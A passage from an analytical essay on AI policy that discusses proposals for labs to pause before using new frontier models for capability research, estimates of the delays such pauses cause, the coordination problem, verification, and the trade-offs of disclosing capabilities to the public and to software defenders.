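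Anthropic also announced an experiment that could matter more. For 14 days after it trains each model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei suggested that the law should require 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, also estimated what such rules would do, using the AI Futures Project's model:

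| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | not given | not given | 126 days |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months | not given |

The total delay can be longer than the waiting period because the wait recurs with every new model, but it isn't much longer because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates depend on the same underlying model, so their rough agreement only weakly confirms them. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick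 fog.

### What a three-month lead can pay for

Suppose a lab's closest rival is three months behind and keeps going at its usual pace. If the lab stops completely, the rival catches up after three months. If the lab works at half speed, the rival catches up after six months, during which the lab makes three months' progress. At 90% speed, the rival catches up after 30 months, during which the lab makes 27 months' progress. In each case the lab has delayed its own work by three months, and it can't delay any longer than that without falling behind. The six months of control work in Bostrom's example would leave this lab three months behind.

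A leader that stops will keep its lead for longer if its rival depends on it. A developer that trains on a stronger model's answers, or waits to see which ideas work, will have less to copy when the leader stops. If its pace falls by half, it needs six months to catch up. A closed lab with its own research programme would probably slow down much less, so a leader can expect this slowdown mainly from followers further back.

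Amodei says American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the first of the two essays, he wrote that an extra year or two for alignment work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. One year is as long as the largest lead over China he describes, and much longer than any American lab's lead over its nearest rival. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and so probably an agreement with China. Both could be right, since reasonable precautions might take far less time than making the risk very small.

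Long delays therefore depend on rivals waiting too. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, said that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. This is the prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline. Every lab might prefer that all of them wait, but each does better by carrying on, whatever the others do. The statement asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for a joint slowdown.

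*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a different kind of bargain, in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When being first is very valuable, the bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. Ordinary publication doesn't create the same incentive, because rivals get the research whether or not they show restraint.

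### Who gets to check

A joint slowdown only works if labs can tell whether the others are keeping to it. After an earlier slowdown at Anthropic, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions. Anthropic has said that a pause would hold only if the leading labs joined and could credibly show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, one of the critics in the article, doubted that Anthropic wanted to slow down.

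Disclosure has benefits besides helping to enforce agreements. Bostrom points out that developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because they get more objective feedback on whether a system works than on whether it is safe. Outside experts would therefore help safety more than capabilities. Governments can also prepare better if they know what is coming, which is close to Christiano's argument for publishing evidence about what agents can do. Without a credible source, people can dismiss reports of rapid progress inside a lab as hype.

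Opponents reply that disclosure speeds up rivals. Internal test results show rivals which research directions work and help them raise money. Access to an unreleased model lets rivals train on its answers. Employees allowed to talk freely about how their lab uses its models could accidentally reveal a lot. If careful companies tend to guard their secrets best, forced disclosure could hurt them more than their reckless competitors.

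Some supporters of disclosure answer that rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, and that foreign governments will find out anyway. The Manhattan Project, for example, stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. This argument applies better to China's government than to a small open developer, which has no spies and might learn a great deal from a published result.

The two sides often mean different things by disclosure. When a lab says its model can find certain software flaws, the public learns something important, but competitors learn little about how to train such a model. Competitors would learn much more from a detailed account of the training method, which would be of little use to the public. Labs can therefore avoid some of the conflict by publishing what their models can do and keeping the training methods private. Even so, announcing a capability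 shows rivals that it is possible, and in a highly decisive race it could push a close rival into taking more risks.

A lab can also share information with a few people instead of everyone. Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compares this to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The redactions in METR's assessment show the drawback of such an arrangement. They kept information from competitors but also from all other readers, who had to take METR's word for much of the assessment.

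Open-weight models make timing more important because they trail closed models in hacking by only about half a year. Defenders have to fix whatever a new ability threatens before anyone can download a model that has it.

Suppose a lab first sees a new hacking ability on 1 January and releases the model on 1 April, and an open-weight model matches it on 1 September. Defenders have five months to prepare if they learn about the ability at release, or eight if the lab warns them on 1 January.

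A safety delay can even shorten the time defenders have. If the lab postpones the release to mid-May without telling anyone, and the open developer independently builds an equally capable model by 1 September as before, defenders have only three and a half months. If the open developer was waiting to copy the lab's model, its date moves back too and defenders lose no time. The lab can't be sure which will happen, so it should warn defenders before the delay starts. Maintainers of widely used software need to know what kinds of flaw the model can find, and the lab can tell them that without explaining how it trained the model.
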